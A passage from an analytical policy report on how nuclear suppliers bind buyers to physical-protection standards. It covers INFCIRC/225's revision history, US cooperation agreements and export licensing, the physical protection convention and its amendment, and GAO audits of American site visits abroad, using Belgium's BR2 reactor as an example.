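The table's limits also don't depend on how hard the stolen material would be to use. The uranium in BR2's assemblies is mixed with aluminium and encased in metal, and a thief would have to separate it. In Physics Today, a manager for the reactor called that process "extremely complicated", while Alan Kuperman, a nonproliferation scholar who opposed the 2016 application, considered it relatively simple. The article gave the IAEA's estimate of the time needed as one to three weeks. In 1989 the agency listed chemical form and dilution among the factors that determine a material's hazard, but its table gives pure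 metal and fresh fuel the same limits.

### How the standard changed between 1972 and 2011

The agency's first recommendations came from a panel of experts convened by the Director General and appeared as a booklet in 1972. American agencies debated these recommendations in 1974 as a possible minimum for all suppliers. Another expert group revised them in 1975, when they first appeared as INFCIRC/225, and an advisory group made further changes in 1977.

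According to DFAT, the drafters of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took many elements, including a category table, from the 1977 revision of the recommendations. The IAEA then updated the recommendations in 1989, partly to reflect the consensus on the treaty, and again in 1993, partly to bring them into line with it. The 1999 revision separated the measures against theft more clearly from those against sabotage.

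Governments amended the treaty in 2005 to cover material in domestic use and the sabotage of facilities. DFAT noted that the amendment included twelve fundamental principles that the IAEA's board had adopted in September 2001. The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, published in 2011, organised its recommendations around the same principles. According to Bunn and colleagues, it was the first version to recommend protecting digital systems from cyberattack, holding regular exercises with mock attackers, and running programmes to keep security working over the long term.

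Reaching agreement took years. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012) described a five-year effort under American leadership. Matter gave the stages of the formal negotiation:

- Experts from 25 states took part in six consultancy meetings, the first in July 2008.
- Seven experts met four times to draft the text.
- Forty states discussed the draft at a technical meeting, and all IAEA members then had 120 days to comment.
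- Forty-four states met in September 2010 and recommended a final text.

The category limits hardly changed through all this. The IAEA recorded in 1989 that a number of governments wanted a review of the table "as soon as possible", but that year's text has the same limits for Categories I and II as the current one. Matter confirms that the fifth revision kept the table from the fourth. The treaty probably made change harder, since governments that changed the IAEA's table would have had to amend the treaty too or accept two different tables.

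### The revision now under way

Revision 5 is still the current text in late 2026, 15 years after its publication. The IAEA began reviewing its main security publications in 2019. According to Lackner, member states decided in 2024 to revise the top four together, and the committee responsible for security guidance approved the project proposals at the end of that year. Technical experts began work in early 2025.

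The World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Chair's report* (2025), a summary of a committee meeting, placed all four documents at Step 5 of the IAEA's process, the drafting stage. It listed a further expert meeting for August 2025 and a technical meeting for October. The committee had set tentative dates for its own meetings in June and November 2026. In February, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) described the revision as still in progress.

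Stronger protection against insider threats is high on the list of proposed changes. Nearly every theft or sabotage case with known details involved an insider, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Revision 5 acknowledges the danger but does not call for a comprehensive programme to reduce it. More than 30 countries have separately committed to such programmes.

Practice can move ahead of the text, as it did in Belgium, BR2's home country. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 power reactor. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two people with access to vital areas had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present. It could do this without waiting for a new edition of INFCIRC/225, but a less careful state can omit such measures and still cite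 the 2011 text.

Revision 5 also covers computer security only briefly. Lackner found only two paragraphs that mention cyberattack, and they cover only systems for physical protection, safety and nuclear accounting. She would address computer security throughout the document, because a separate section might look optional. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the 2011 text also largely failed to anticipate drones, AI-assisted attacks and remotely operated small reactors.

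Bunn and colleagues found nothing in Revision 5 about minimising or eliminating HEU, although more than 20 countries had pledged to avoid it in new civilian facilities and to convert or close existing HEU reactors when feasible. Of the missing recommendations, this one would matter most for a reactor like BR2, because an operator can follow every recommendation on guarding HEU without asking whether it needs the material. Bunn and colleagues also wanted the text to recommend regular peer reviews by outside experts and continuous improvement.

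Lackner argues for a smaller revision. The approved proposal covers insiders, computer security and new technologies but repeatedly describes the changes as limited. She thinks a short list of changes is more likely to win agreement quickly, and that the text should avoid naming particular technologies because it must last at least ten years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also wants to leave detailed methods to lower-level guides that the IAEA can update faster, but it would write firmer expectations into the main document. The case for firmer wording is strongest on insiders, because that threat is old and well documented and will not become obsolete as technology changes.

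### Why suppliers point to an outside standard

The main advantage of an IAEA standard is that buyers helped write it. The committee that advised on the 1989 revision had participants and observers from 21 countries, including Cuba, Egypt, India, Iraq and Pakistan, none of which belonged to the suppliers' group. A government that resents conditions set by exporters has less reason to resent recommendations that its own experts could discuss. American leadership of the fifth revision weakens this argument somewhat, but the Americans still had to persuade the other governments taking part.

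A shared standard also saves work. A country that buys a reactor from Russia and fuel from the United States can plan its defences around one set of recommendations. Small supplier states do not need their own experts on vault doors and alarm systems, because they can use the IAEA's text and the more detailed guides that supplement it, which the agency keeps up to date.

But suppliers also have to wait for the IAEA to revise the standard. All member states need to agree to a change, which Lackner calls "a complicated proposition". Twelve years passed between the last two revisions, and the current gap is already longer. Such slow revision may be tolerable for rules about fences, but it is a serious weakness for computer security, and would be for any export condition that referred to security levels for AI models.

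Terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" let states with very different police forces and budgets accept the same document, but they also leave room for dispute. The IAEA issued separate guidance on the 1993 revision to help states apply it "uniformly and rigorously", which suggests that the recommendations alone were not enough. When suppliers make the recommendations a condition of sale, that condition is ambiguous too. A buyer can argue that weak defences are appropriate to the threat it has identified, and the supplier may not know what that threat is.

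Lackner found that some agreements between suppliers and buyers require compliance with "all future revisions" of INFCIRC/225, while many others name a particular edition. Including future revisions keeps the condition current but commits the buyer to duties that haven't been written yet. Naming an edition gives the buyer certainty, but the protection it requires can become outdated. For example, a buyer whose agreement refers only to the 1999 edition has not promised its supplier to follow the recommendations on cyberattack that the IAEA added in 2011.

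## How the guideline becomes a binding duty

Neither the NSG's guidelines nor INFCIRC/225 places a legal duty on a country that buys nuclear fuel. To create one, a supplier uses its own law and an agreement with the buyer's government. The law sets out when the supplier's officials may license an export, but it has no force in the buyer's country. The agreement makes the buyer's promise of protection an obligation under international law. The United States uses both, and the highly enriched uranium it exports for Belgium's BR2 research reactor must meet the requirements of both.

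### The cooperation agreement

The Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have an agreement with a country or group of countries before exporting reactors or reactor fuel there, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for Congress. Officials call it a Section 123 agreement, after the part of the Act that lists what it must contain. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* listed 26 in force in December 2024, covering 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan. The agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, took effect in April 1996 and covers Belgium.

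Congress made physical security a compulsory part of these agreements in 1978. Under the chapter of the U.S. Code that opens with *Effect of international arrangements*, the partner must guarantee that "adequate physical security will be maintained" for the nuclear material it receives and for any plutonium or enriched uranium it uses in an American reactor or produces with one. A country that loads Russian fuel into an American reactor therefore has a duty to the United States to guard both that fuel and the plutonium that forms in it.

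The American agreement with Australia, in force since December 2010, shows how governments handle a word as loose as "adequate". *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, by three officials of Australia's safeguards office (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), quotes its review clause. The two governments review the adequacy of protection at regular intervals and whenever either thinks that "revised measures may be required". Either side can therefore ask for better protection without renegotiating the agreement, but the other is bound only to consult.

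*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined all 27 agreements then in force. It found a review clause in most of them, but none gave the United States a right to check the protection for itself. The agreements are generally reciprocal, so the United States promises to guard Australian uranium just as Australia promises to guard American material.

The President may exempt an agreement from the security guarantee, or from any of the eight other requirements, if requiring it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. Without an exemption, the agreement can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a law to stop it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement in force needed a presidential exemption, although a 2006 law separately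 exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements.

The latest agreement, with Saudi Arabia, went to Congress on 24 August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), it takes effect after 90 days unless Congress acts. Because this procedure is for agreements without exemptions, the Saudi agreement should contain the security guarantee. A Saudi statement in World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* promised cooperation under "the highest international standards" of nuclear security, a phrase too vague for a regulator to apply.

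### The export licence

An agreement makes trade possible but does not authorise any particular shipment. The exporter also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The 1978 law connects this licence to the international guidelines. Under the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, an export may go ahead only if the recipient will maintain adequate physical security. Congress gave the Commission sixty days to set the required levels by regulation, and these had to be, in the Commission's judgement, "no less strict" than those in any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes. This made the NSG's text a legal minimum inside the United States, although it did not become binding internationally.

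The Commission put the criterion into section 110.42 of its rules, *Export licensing criteria*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The criterion is wider than the guarantee in the cooperation agreements, which covers only nuclear material. An exporter of a whole reactor must also satisfy the Commission that the recipient will protect the reactor itself, since it could be sabotaged. The rules have no physical-security criterion for lesser nuclear equipment, heavy water or nuclear-grade graphite. A buyer of these must accept safeguards and promise not to use them in a bomb or pass them on without American consent.

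HEU fuel for a research reactor such as BR2 has to meet three further tests:

- No fuel enriched to less than 20% can yet do the job in that reactor.
- The recipient has promised to switch to such a fuel once one is available.
- The United States is actively developing one.

A substitute for HEU counts as available only if it has passed an American qualification programme and would not greatly raise the reactor's total operating cost. INFCIRC/225 does not require operators to give up HEU, so the United States has added that condition on its own, as the NSG's guidelines allow. It is another conduct condition because it commits the operator to change how it runs the reactor.

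The licensing rules require much less on safety. Before licensing a reactor export, the Commission must find that it poses no unreasonable risk to public health and safety "in the United States", but the criterion does not mention the people who will live near the reactor.

The rules for exporting certain radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry come closer to a safety condition. The Commission must consider whether the importing country has the skills, resources and regulators to manage the material "in a safe and secure manner". But it only has to weigh this factor, and it may still license the export in exceptional circumstances, such as a considerable medical need.

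### The assurance and the judgement

Under section 110.44 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Physical security standards*, protection in the recipient country is adequate if it is "at least comparable" to the recommendations in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The word "comparable" allows a country to use different methods if they work as well.

The recipient's government must assure the United States in writing that its protection meets the standard. The Commission relies on this assurance and on information from visits, exchanges with that government and other sources. A government that gave a false assurance would have misled its supplier, but the assurance alone does not prove that the protection is in place.

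American officials told GAO that before each transfer they also obtain written assurances through an exchange of diplomatic notes, in which the partner confirms that the terms of the cooperation agreement will apply to the material. An agreement may be decades old by the time a shipment leaves, and the notes show that the current government knows and accepts its terms.

The Commission judges each country as a whole, so one decision about Belgium covers BR2 and every other Belgian site that might receive American material. It keeps each judgement under review. Judging by country saves work and suits a standard that national governments apply through their own regulators, but it can miss a badly guarded building in a country with good rules.

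If the Commission finds that an export does not meet the criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order, on the same grounds as for exempting an agreement. Congress then has 60 days of session to object. The physical-security criterion therefore binds the Commission, but the President can set it aside publicly and for a stated reason.

### Australia, Canada and the IAEA

Every treaty under which Australia supplies uranium requires both sides to follow the IAEA's recommendations, INFCIRC/225, for the nuclear material it covers, according to Everton and colleagues. This makes the recommendations binding on buyers of Australian uranium, which GAO put at about 13% of the world's uranium exports in 2011. Canada and the United States have similar provisions in their agreements.

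A country can also receive material through the IAEA. GAO identified a set of three-way project and supply agreements between the United States, Mexico and the agency, and noted earlier ones with Malaysia and Yugoslavia. Under these agreements, the recipient has treaty obligations to both the IAEA and the supplier. GAO did not describe the agreements' security terms, so they are weaker evidence than the Australian agreements of how suppliers bind buyers.

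Lackner found that some agreements name one edition of INFCIRC/225, while others follow its revisions. The American licensing rule refers to the "current version" but names Revision 5 of January 2011, so a sixth revision would not become part of the rule until the Commission amended it. The Commission amended the section in July 2010, before Revision 5 existed, and did not amend it again until July 2014, so the rule did not refer to Revision 5 for at least three and a half years after its publication.

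The Australian officials cite INFCIRC/225 without specifying an edition. They warn that any revision could change the legal obligations in existing agreements, which makes sense only if at least some of those agreements apply whichever version is current. They describe the Canadian provisions just as briefly.

Whether an old agreement follows new editions of the guideline depends largely on its wording. The Commission can update its own rule without asking any trading partner, because the rule governs only future licences. Material already delivered stays under the terms of the agreement. If that agreement names an old edition, the supplier has to persuade the recipient to amend a treaty, which Everton and colleagues call "not trivial" even when the changes are minor. A review clause like the one between Australia and the United States makes updating easier if both sides want to use it.

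Agreements that follow the current edition carry a different risk, since the IAEA could make the text less useful to suppliers. The agency has been arranging its security guidance in tiers, with general recommendations above and detailed guides below. Everton and colleagues worried that a sixth revision might lose its detail to the lower tier. Suppliers would then hold legally binding promises to follow a document too general to measure anyone's protection against. They considered several remedies:

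- Agreements could also refer to the detailed guides, but these might be too prescriptive to serve as treaty obligations.
- The IAEA could keep INFCIRC/225 as a separate document, at the cost of two competing standards.
- Suppliers could accept a general standard for most sites and add detailed rules only for Category I material, perhaps in an annex to the agreement.

The last idea looks the most practical because governments would need to negotiate details only where a theft could lead most directly to a bomb, and most civil sites hold only low-enriched fuel.

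In a separate provision of the U.S. Code, Congress called for a review of whether the IAEA's recommendations were adequate to deter theft, sabotage and terrorism, with the results to go to the agency's Director General. A supplier that adopts an outside standard can still press for a better one through such a review.

### Material sent before 1978

The 1978 law could not change agreements that other governments had already signed. In 2011 GAO found that three of the 27 agreements in force did not require partners to maintain adequate physical security. All three were negotiated before 1978. GAO also reported that the United States had sent material before 1978 to three countries that had not made the same commitments to protect it. It did not name the agreements or the countries.

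Licensing did not close the gap because of how the export criteria are worded. The criteria on safeguards and on explosive use apply to items the United States proposes to export and to those "previously exported" under the same agreement. The physical-security criterion mentions only items proposed for export and material produced by using them. The State Department relied on this difference in 1978, when the Commission's members wanted written promises about earlier deliveries.

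A country with an old agreement therefore has to give an assurance when it orders new fuel, but the assurance need not cover material it already holds. If the country wants nothing more from the United States, it has little reason to promise anything. The supplier's best remedy may be to take the material back, as the United States did with a large quantity of used HEU fuel from one of the three countries.

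The number of old agreements has probably fallen since GAO's count. The online encyclopedia entry *Section 123 Agreement* lists Thailand's agreement as running from 1974 to 2014 and a new one as starting in 2025. The new agreement had to meet the current requirements, whether or not the old one was among the three GAO counted.

Congress had hoped to protect more than American supplies. Another part of the U.S. Code describes a policy of adequate physical security for all nuclear activities, whatever the origin of the material. Bilateral supply agreements could not achieve that, because a supplier cannot set terms for material it neither sold nor helped to make.

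### The Convention and its Amendment

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in 1987. It requires each party to protect civilian nuclear material on its territory during international transport, whoever supplied it (text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies briefing book). The required levels of protection closely match those in the NSG's Annex C.

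The Convention also contains a firmer export condition than paragraph 3 of the NSG guidelines. A party "shall not export" nuclear material unless it has received assurances that the material will be protected at those levels throughout the international journey, from the time it leaves the sender's facility until it arrives at the receiver's. For BR2's fuel, this duty doesn't cover the long-term task of guarding the fuel after it reaches the reactor.

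The Convention's text suggests that sovereignty is the reason for this limit. Apart from its express commitments, the Convention does not affect each state's sovereign rights over nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport. French officials had raised the same concern in 1974, when they objected to foreign inspectors near their police. International transport was easier to agree on because a shipment passes through several jurisdictions and no government can protect it alone.

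The parties did accept some duties concerning domestic material. Each had to make the theft of nuclear material a crime, and to prosecute suspects found on its territory or extradite them. The Convention could therefore require a government to punish theft from a reactor store without requiring it to guard the store.

In July 2005 the parties adopted an amendment to fill this gap, but it could not take effect until two-thirds of them had ratified it. Nicaragua's ratification in April 2016 brought the number to 102, and the Amendment entered into force on 8 May. The Convention then had 152 parties, so 50 were not yet bound by the new duties. More have since joined the Amendment.

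Under the Amendment, each party must run a physical-protection system for its civilian nuclear material and facilities. The system must guard against theft and sabotage, provide for the rapid recovery of stolen material and limit the radiological harm from an attack. Each party must also have laws on physical protection and an authority to enforce them. The Amendment also added smuggling nuclear material and sabotaging a nuclear facility to the list of crimes.

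Parties must apply twelve fundamental principles, including that a state should inspect its own facilities and punish operators that break the rules. But they need to do so only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and they may exclude material that they reasonably judge not to need such protection. The preamble says that international recommendations on physical protection, which include INFCIRC/225, "can provide guidance", but it does not oblige anyone to follow them. A supplier that wants protection at the level of INFCIRC/225 must therefore ask for it in its own agreement.

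The Amendment also left the export condition unchanged. Exporters must still obtain assurances only for the international journey, even though the recipient may now have a treaty duty to protect the material after it arrives. No global treaty requires a supplier to check that duty before selling.

### Who can demand protection

If Belgium let security at BR2 decline, the cooperation agreement would allow the United States to ask for consultations and refuse the next fuel licence. A neighbouring country that feared a theft could do neither, because Belgium made its promise of security to the United States and the other parties to the agreement. That promise also covers only material with an American connection. The United States would have no claim under the agreement to have other fuel in the same store protected, even though a thief could use it too.

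Each state owes its duties under the amended Convention to all the other states that have accepted it. Any of those states, even one that had never sold Belgium anything, could object to weak protection of any civilian material in the store. The parties to a dispute must first consult. If they cannot settle it, any of them can take the case to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state may opt out of arbitration and the Court when it joins, and the broad wording of the principles would make a breach hard to prove.

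A supplier can offer a more immediate incentive than a treaty can, because the recipient wants its next delivery. It can also ask for a higher and more precise standard than over a hundred governments would accept in a treaty. But its claim on the recipient may weaken when the trade ends. The Atomic Energy Act requires partners to keep safeguards on American material for as long as they hold it, even if the agreement ends. The Act's paragraph on physical security has no such wording, so whether that duty outlasts an agreement depends on the agreement's terms. This matters in practice because some agreements do lapse. According to *Section 123 Agreement*, the American agreements with Bangladesh and South Africa lapsed in 2012 and 2022, respectively. A party to the Convention can also leave, on 180 days' notice, but its duty to protect nuclear material does not end when a supply contract does.

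## How compliance is checked

IAEA inspectors can enter a research reactor to count its fuel, but no international body has a general right to inspect the guards, fences and alarms around it. The 27 American nuclear cooperation agreements that GAO reviewed in 2011 did not provide such a right either, so American officials need a buyer's permission to check whether it is keeping its physical-protection commitments.

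### Inspectors for the fuel but not for the guards

The NPT requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, and so to admit IAEA inspectors. Physical protection has no such arrangement, and the IAEA's recommendations on it, INFCIRC/225, call on each government to check its own operators. According to GAO, neither those recommendations nor the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material gives one state a right to verify another's protection.

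Outsiders can check a recipient state's nuclear security in two main ways, both of which need the state's consent. A supplier's officials can make a physical protection visit, as American teams have done since 1974. The IAEA can send foreign experts through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) if the state asks for them.

| | Safeguards inspection | American physical protection visit | IPPAS mission |
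|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether declared material is present and in peaceful use | Whether the protection of American-supplied material meets INFCIRC/225 | National rules on physical protection, and practice at selected sites |
| Basis for access | The state's safeguards agreement | The host's permission | The host's request |
| Visitors | IAEA inspectors | American officials and laboratory experts | Experts from several countries, assembled by the IAEA |
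| Effect of a bad result | The IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. | The team makes recommendations, which do not bind the host. | The team gives the host confidential advice. |

Safeguards inspections can reveal a theft only after it has happened, and the inspectors' figures do little to help a supplier locate its own material. The IAEA keeps those figures confidential unless the parties agree otherwise, and it does not record which supplier's conditions apply to which fuel.

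A right of entry does not guarantee frequent inspections. According to GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), the IAEA was carrying out only half of its estimated routine inspection effort, and its inspectors visited some research reactors with HEU less than once a year. The IAEA estimated that pure, unirradiated HEU could be turned into usable bomb material in 7 to 10 days, so a yearly inspection could easily come too late.

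### Why governments withhold a right of inspection

The State Department wrote in its reply to the 2011 audit that all states regard physical protection as a question of sovereignty. The reason is partly practical, since only the host government can command its police, and it may know of threats that it will not discuss with a foreign supplier. That is a good reason to let the host decide how to protect a site, but a weaker one to refuse a check afterwards, because a visitor can find out whether an alarm works without commanding the guards. Governments have also accepted foreign safeguards inspectors at the same reactors.

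American and foreign officials told GAO that supplier and host countries share a strong interest in preventing misuse of the material. This helps explain why states saw less need to inspect physical security than to inspect nuclear fuel, where inspectors look for cheating by the government itself. But a shared interest does not ensure adequate security. American teams have found many sites below the international standard in countries whose governments presumably wanted them secure.

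French officials raised a more concrete objection in 1974: secrecy. A description of guard posts and alarm circuits would help an attacker. The United States has the same worry about its own sites, because its agreements are reciprocal and a right to inspect a partner's stores could oblige it to open American ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that the country might have to share sensitive details of its facilities with dozens of governments, most of which have no authority to receive them.

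The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see the details. That risk is a reason not to circulate security plans widely, but a much weaker reason to turn away a small, vetted team that reports only whether a site meets the standard. Dozens of governments have allowed American teams into nuclear sites on roughly those terms.

A few agreements provide for some kind of access. A document linked to the 2008 American agreement with India allows the two sides to hold consultation visits at two plants for reprocessing fuel that is subject to American conditions. If the IAEA fails to apply safeguards as required, the 1988 agreement with Japan allows either party to enter any place necessary to account for nuclear material and to take its own measurements. That clause covers accounting for the material but not guarding it. Still, both examples show that a sovereign buyer can agree in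 advance to some foreign access.

### How an American visit works

American officials described the procedure to GAO in 2011:

1. The agencies choose a country by the type, quantity and form of the American material it holds. Category I stocks have priority, and an expected delivery or an earlier bad result can also prompt a visit.
2. The State Department helps arrange the visit with the host government, which can refuse, delay or limit it.
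3. The Department of Energy leads the team. It brings officials from the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and experts from the national laboratories. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency has taken part since 1988.
4. The team discusses the country's nuclear security rules with its officials. It then goes to one or more facilities, most often research reactors with HEU, and observes the protection there.
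5. The team judges whether the site meets the intent of INFCIRC/225 and briefs the host government, sometimes with recommendations. The host decides whether the site's operator may attend.

The host is free to ignore the recommendations, as GAO pointed out in 1994.

Hosts have had very different experiences of these visits. GAO's auditors went to four facilities that held American material. At one, representatives described a recent visit as a "tour" that left them with some general observations and nothing in writing. The Department of Energy objected to the word, saying the team had done an in-depth assessment and explained its observations orally. By February 2011 the department had begun to hand over its briefing slides. Officials in another country said they had learned "quite a lot" and hoped the exchange would continue.

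Some hosts dispute the judgement. In the early 2000s a team found numerous security problems at a research reactor. The site supervisor objected that physical security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA guidelines, INFCIRC/225, were open to interpretation. The second objection is hard to dismiss because the guidelines are loosely worded.

The host also controls what the team sees. In 1982 GAO reported that some teams had to visit "representative" facilities instead of those that handled American material. A team can learn something about national practice from such a visit, but little about the facilities that hold the material. Decades later, GAO's auditors could inspect the guards and fences outside a building with Category I material but could not go in.

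The American government nevertheless relies heavily on these visits. Speaker's notes in *International Nuclear Security Program* (2012), a presentation by NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, call them the "primary means" of meeting the legal requirement that recipients protect American material. One slide gives over 170 visits in 48 countries since 1974, but its notes give 130 without explaining the difference. Energy Department officials told GAO that no American law sets how often teams must visit.

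### What the visits found

GAO collected the agencies' records of 55 visits from 1994 through 2010 and sorted them by whether the visiting team judged that the site met the IAEA guidelines.

| Result | Visits | Share of all 55 visits | Share of the 48 with a known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the guidelines | 27 | 49% | 56% |
| Did not meet them | 21 | 38% | 44% |
| Unknown | 7 | 13% | Not applicable |

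The seven results are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the agencies lacked the paperwork. The success rate would be 49% if all seven sites had failed and 62% if all had passed. GAO reported that countries met the guidelines about half the time, which in effect counts every unknown result as a failure.

These percentages don't show what share of foreign sites are secure, because the agencies did not choose sites at random. They gave priority to dangerous material and to places with earlier problems, and they visited some sites more than once, so weak sites may be over-represented. But a government with something to hide may have kept the team away. The IAEA also revised the standard, INFCIRC/225, in 1999, partway through the period, so a site could fail under the new text without having become less secure.

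Even so, 21 failures is a lot for partners that had formally promised to comply. Without the visits, the United States might have accepted their written assurances as proof of compliance.

### Gaps in coverage

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that teams return to every country with American Category I material at least once every five years, and the agencies adopted this as a goal. GAO estimated that by 2010 they had met it for two countries and missed it for 21. No agency had a full list of where the material was, so the auditors reconstructed one from export records, fuel returns and visit reports, and corrected it after officials commented.

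The agencies made too few visits to meet the goal easily. They made 55 in 17 years, or a little over three a year, and the goal would have required four or five a year if all 23 countries had held Category I material at the same time. Not all of them held it throughout, but teams also used some of their visits for sites with low-enriched uranium.

Interagency teams had never visited 12 facilities that, according to export records, had received Category I quantities of American HEU. GAO also found no visits to four others that still held Category I material. Energy officials did not make those four a priority because they considered them adequately protected compared with other sites worldwide. That judgment may have been right, but they made it without an interagency visit.

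The agencies were also slow to go back to sites that had failed. In 13 of the 21 cases, at least five years passed before another interagency visit. GAO explained seven of the other eight:

- In three cases the United States removed the vulnerable material within five years.
- In two cases a team returned within that time.
- In the two most recent cases five years had not yet passed.

The Department of Energy replied that formal visits were only one way to follow up. Laboratory experts made informal trips to help with improvements, and American officials stationed in a country could sometimes confirm that the work had been done. This is a fair objection to using the 13 cases as a measure of neglect. It is less reassuring about the checking system, because the agencies had no systematic process for monitoring improvements at sites that had failed.

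Energy officials proposed a simpler measure of success. They said nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two rods of low-enriched fuel disappeared. GAO considered this a poor test, because an agency with incomplete accounts may not know material is missing. Thefts are also rare enough that a badly guarded store can go decades without one. The facility that lost the two rods was still well below the IAEA guidelines in 1990.

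### Locating the material

A supplier needs to know where its material is to plan its visits. In 1992 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report on the location and use of all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported. The agencies involved had 90 days, and they verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7%. American estimates matched the partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight more, the partner did not reply in time.

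Officials had not managed to match their records with the holders' records for the other 16,340 kg, which does not mean the material was missing. They published no update after their January 1993 report. According to GAO, the American database recorded exports accurately but could not show where the material was now or what had happened to it in a reactor.

The American database could contain large errors. In 1994 GAO reported that, according to the database, Japan had produced about 20.3 tonnes of plutonium from American-supplied material between 1978 and 1992. Japan's own records showed 58.7 tonnes. An Energy Department official attributed the gap mainly to limited reporting requirements and a database that had not been adapted to a new agreement.

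By 2011 the United States was comparing its records each year with those of five partners, but only one partner gave figures for each facility. Euratom's annual report was one page long, compared with 69 pages for Japan's, and gave a single total for all Euratom members. The annual figures therefore could not show how much American highly enriched uranium was at Belgium's BR2 reactor. However, the American government had to approve the location of Category I material before it was exported, so it knew where each shipment was meant to go.

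Australia keeps closer track of its uranium. It compares records with every partner each year and reports to its parliament on where the material is. The United States would find such tracking harder because it would have to give its partners the same information in return. Energy officials said that under facility-by-facility accounting, Australia would have to report on only a few sites, while the United States would have to report on hundreds that hold Australian material.

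The Department of Energy completed an initial inventory of American HEU abroad in June 2013. GAO reported in 2015 that the department had found more than 13,000 kg remaining. The department told GAO in June 2017 that it had begun a similar inventory of plutonium and expected it to take years.

### The agencies' objections

All three agencies generally rejected GAO's conclusions in 2011. The State Department wrote that American teams had gained access to every site they had asked to see under the existing agreements. GAO conceded that this might be technically correct, but noted that many important sites had gone years without a visit or had never had one. If the State Department was right, the immediate problem was that the agencies had not asked to visit those sites, and better planning might have achieved more than a new legal right of access. For example, Energy officials had drawn up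 a list of ten priority countries but had not discussed it with the other two agencies.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected that GAO was criticising agencies for failing to do things the law neither required nor authorised. It also pointed out that it reviews a country's security before licensing an export. GAO replied that this review covers conditions at the time of the transfer, whereas many agreements last 30 years or more. GAO had the stronger argument, because a country's government and the guards at its sites can change many times while the fuel is still in storage.

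The agencies also feared that demanding access would backfire. The State Department argued that buyers would choose a supplier with less onerous terms, which would reduce American jobs and influence. The Department of Energy added that security might get worse if countries decided not to sign agreements. Neither agency gave figures, but similar fears about competition had led suppliers to set common conditions in the 1970s. The commercial objection would be much weaker if all the NSG's members demanded the same right, rather than the United States alone.

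### Eleven sites in 2015

Four years later GAO reported an improvement. From April 2009 through March 2015, American teams made 53 assessments at 43 sites. On the first visit, 32 sites met the guidelines and 13 did not. Six of those 13 held Category I material. GAO's counts of passing and failing sites add up to 45, two more than the number of sites, so the success rate was between 71% and 74%. The comparison with the earlier period is loose because the earlier figures count visits instead of sites and the two periods overlap.

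The 2015 audit also identified 11 important sites that no team had visited for at least 20 years. Four were Category I sites and seven were Category II. Together they held 2,261 kg of unirradiated American HEU and 1,327 kg of irradiated HEU. The total of 3,588 kg was roughly a quarter of the American HEU in the 2013 inventory.

By then the teams were doing much better on their five-year goal and had recently visited all seven countries that GAO identified as still holding Category I amounts of American HEU. But the goal was to visit each country, so a team could meet it by going to one reactor without seeing another large store in the same country.

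The Department of Energy said that hosts had delayed or denied some visits because of difficult political circumstances. This weakens the State Department's earlier argument that the existing terms were enough. GAO replied that it was unclear whether the Department of Energy had even asked to visit all 11 sites. Further details of the refusals are classified.

The auditors later recorded what had become of their recommendations.

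| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Seek access rights in new and renewed agreements (2011) | Not implemented |
| Consider making such rights compulsory by law (2011, to Congress) | Not implemented |
| Establish an inventory of weapon-usable material abroad (2011) | Closed as implemented, with HEU done and plutonium begun |
| Obtain annual reports by facility where possible (2011) | Not implemented |
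| Agree on a formal process for choosing sites to visit (2011) | Implemented in 2012 |
| Visit Category I sites that no team had seen (2011) | Closed as implemented, as far as hosts allowed access |
| Visit Category I and II sites after more than five years without a visit (2015) | Closed as implemented |

The agencies improved what they could do on their own but gained no new rights from partner countries. In August 2015 the State Department told GAO that it had not acted on access rights because it did not believe partner countries would accept them. The new agreements that GAO reviewed did not include these rights. The department had not asked its partners for them, though it may have been right that they would refuse.

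The last entry in the table does not show that anyone has since visited the 11 sites. GAO justified closing that recommendation by reusing its comment on a similar recommendation from 2011. The comment describes work that the Department of Energy had finished by September 2014, a year before the audit that named the 11 sites. It also covers only Category I sites, while seven of the 11 were in Category II. GAO's follow-up includes no count of visits after March 2015.

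### Peer review by invitation

A state that does not want a supplier to judge its security can invite the IAEA instead. Through IPPAS, the agency assembles a team of international experts to compare the state's system with IAEA guidance and suggest improvements. IPPAS had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries by December 2010, according to GAO, and the United States has since received two more, in 2013 and 2024.

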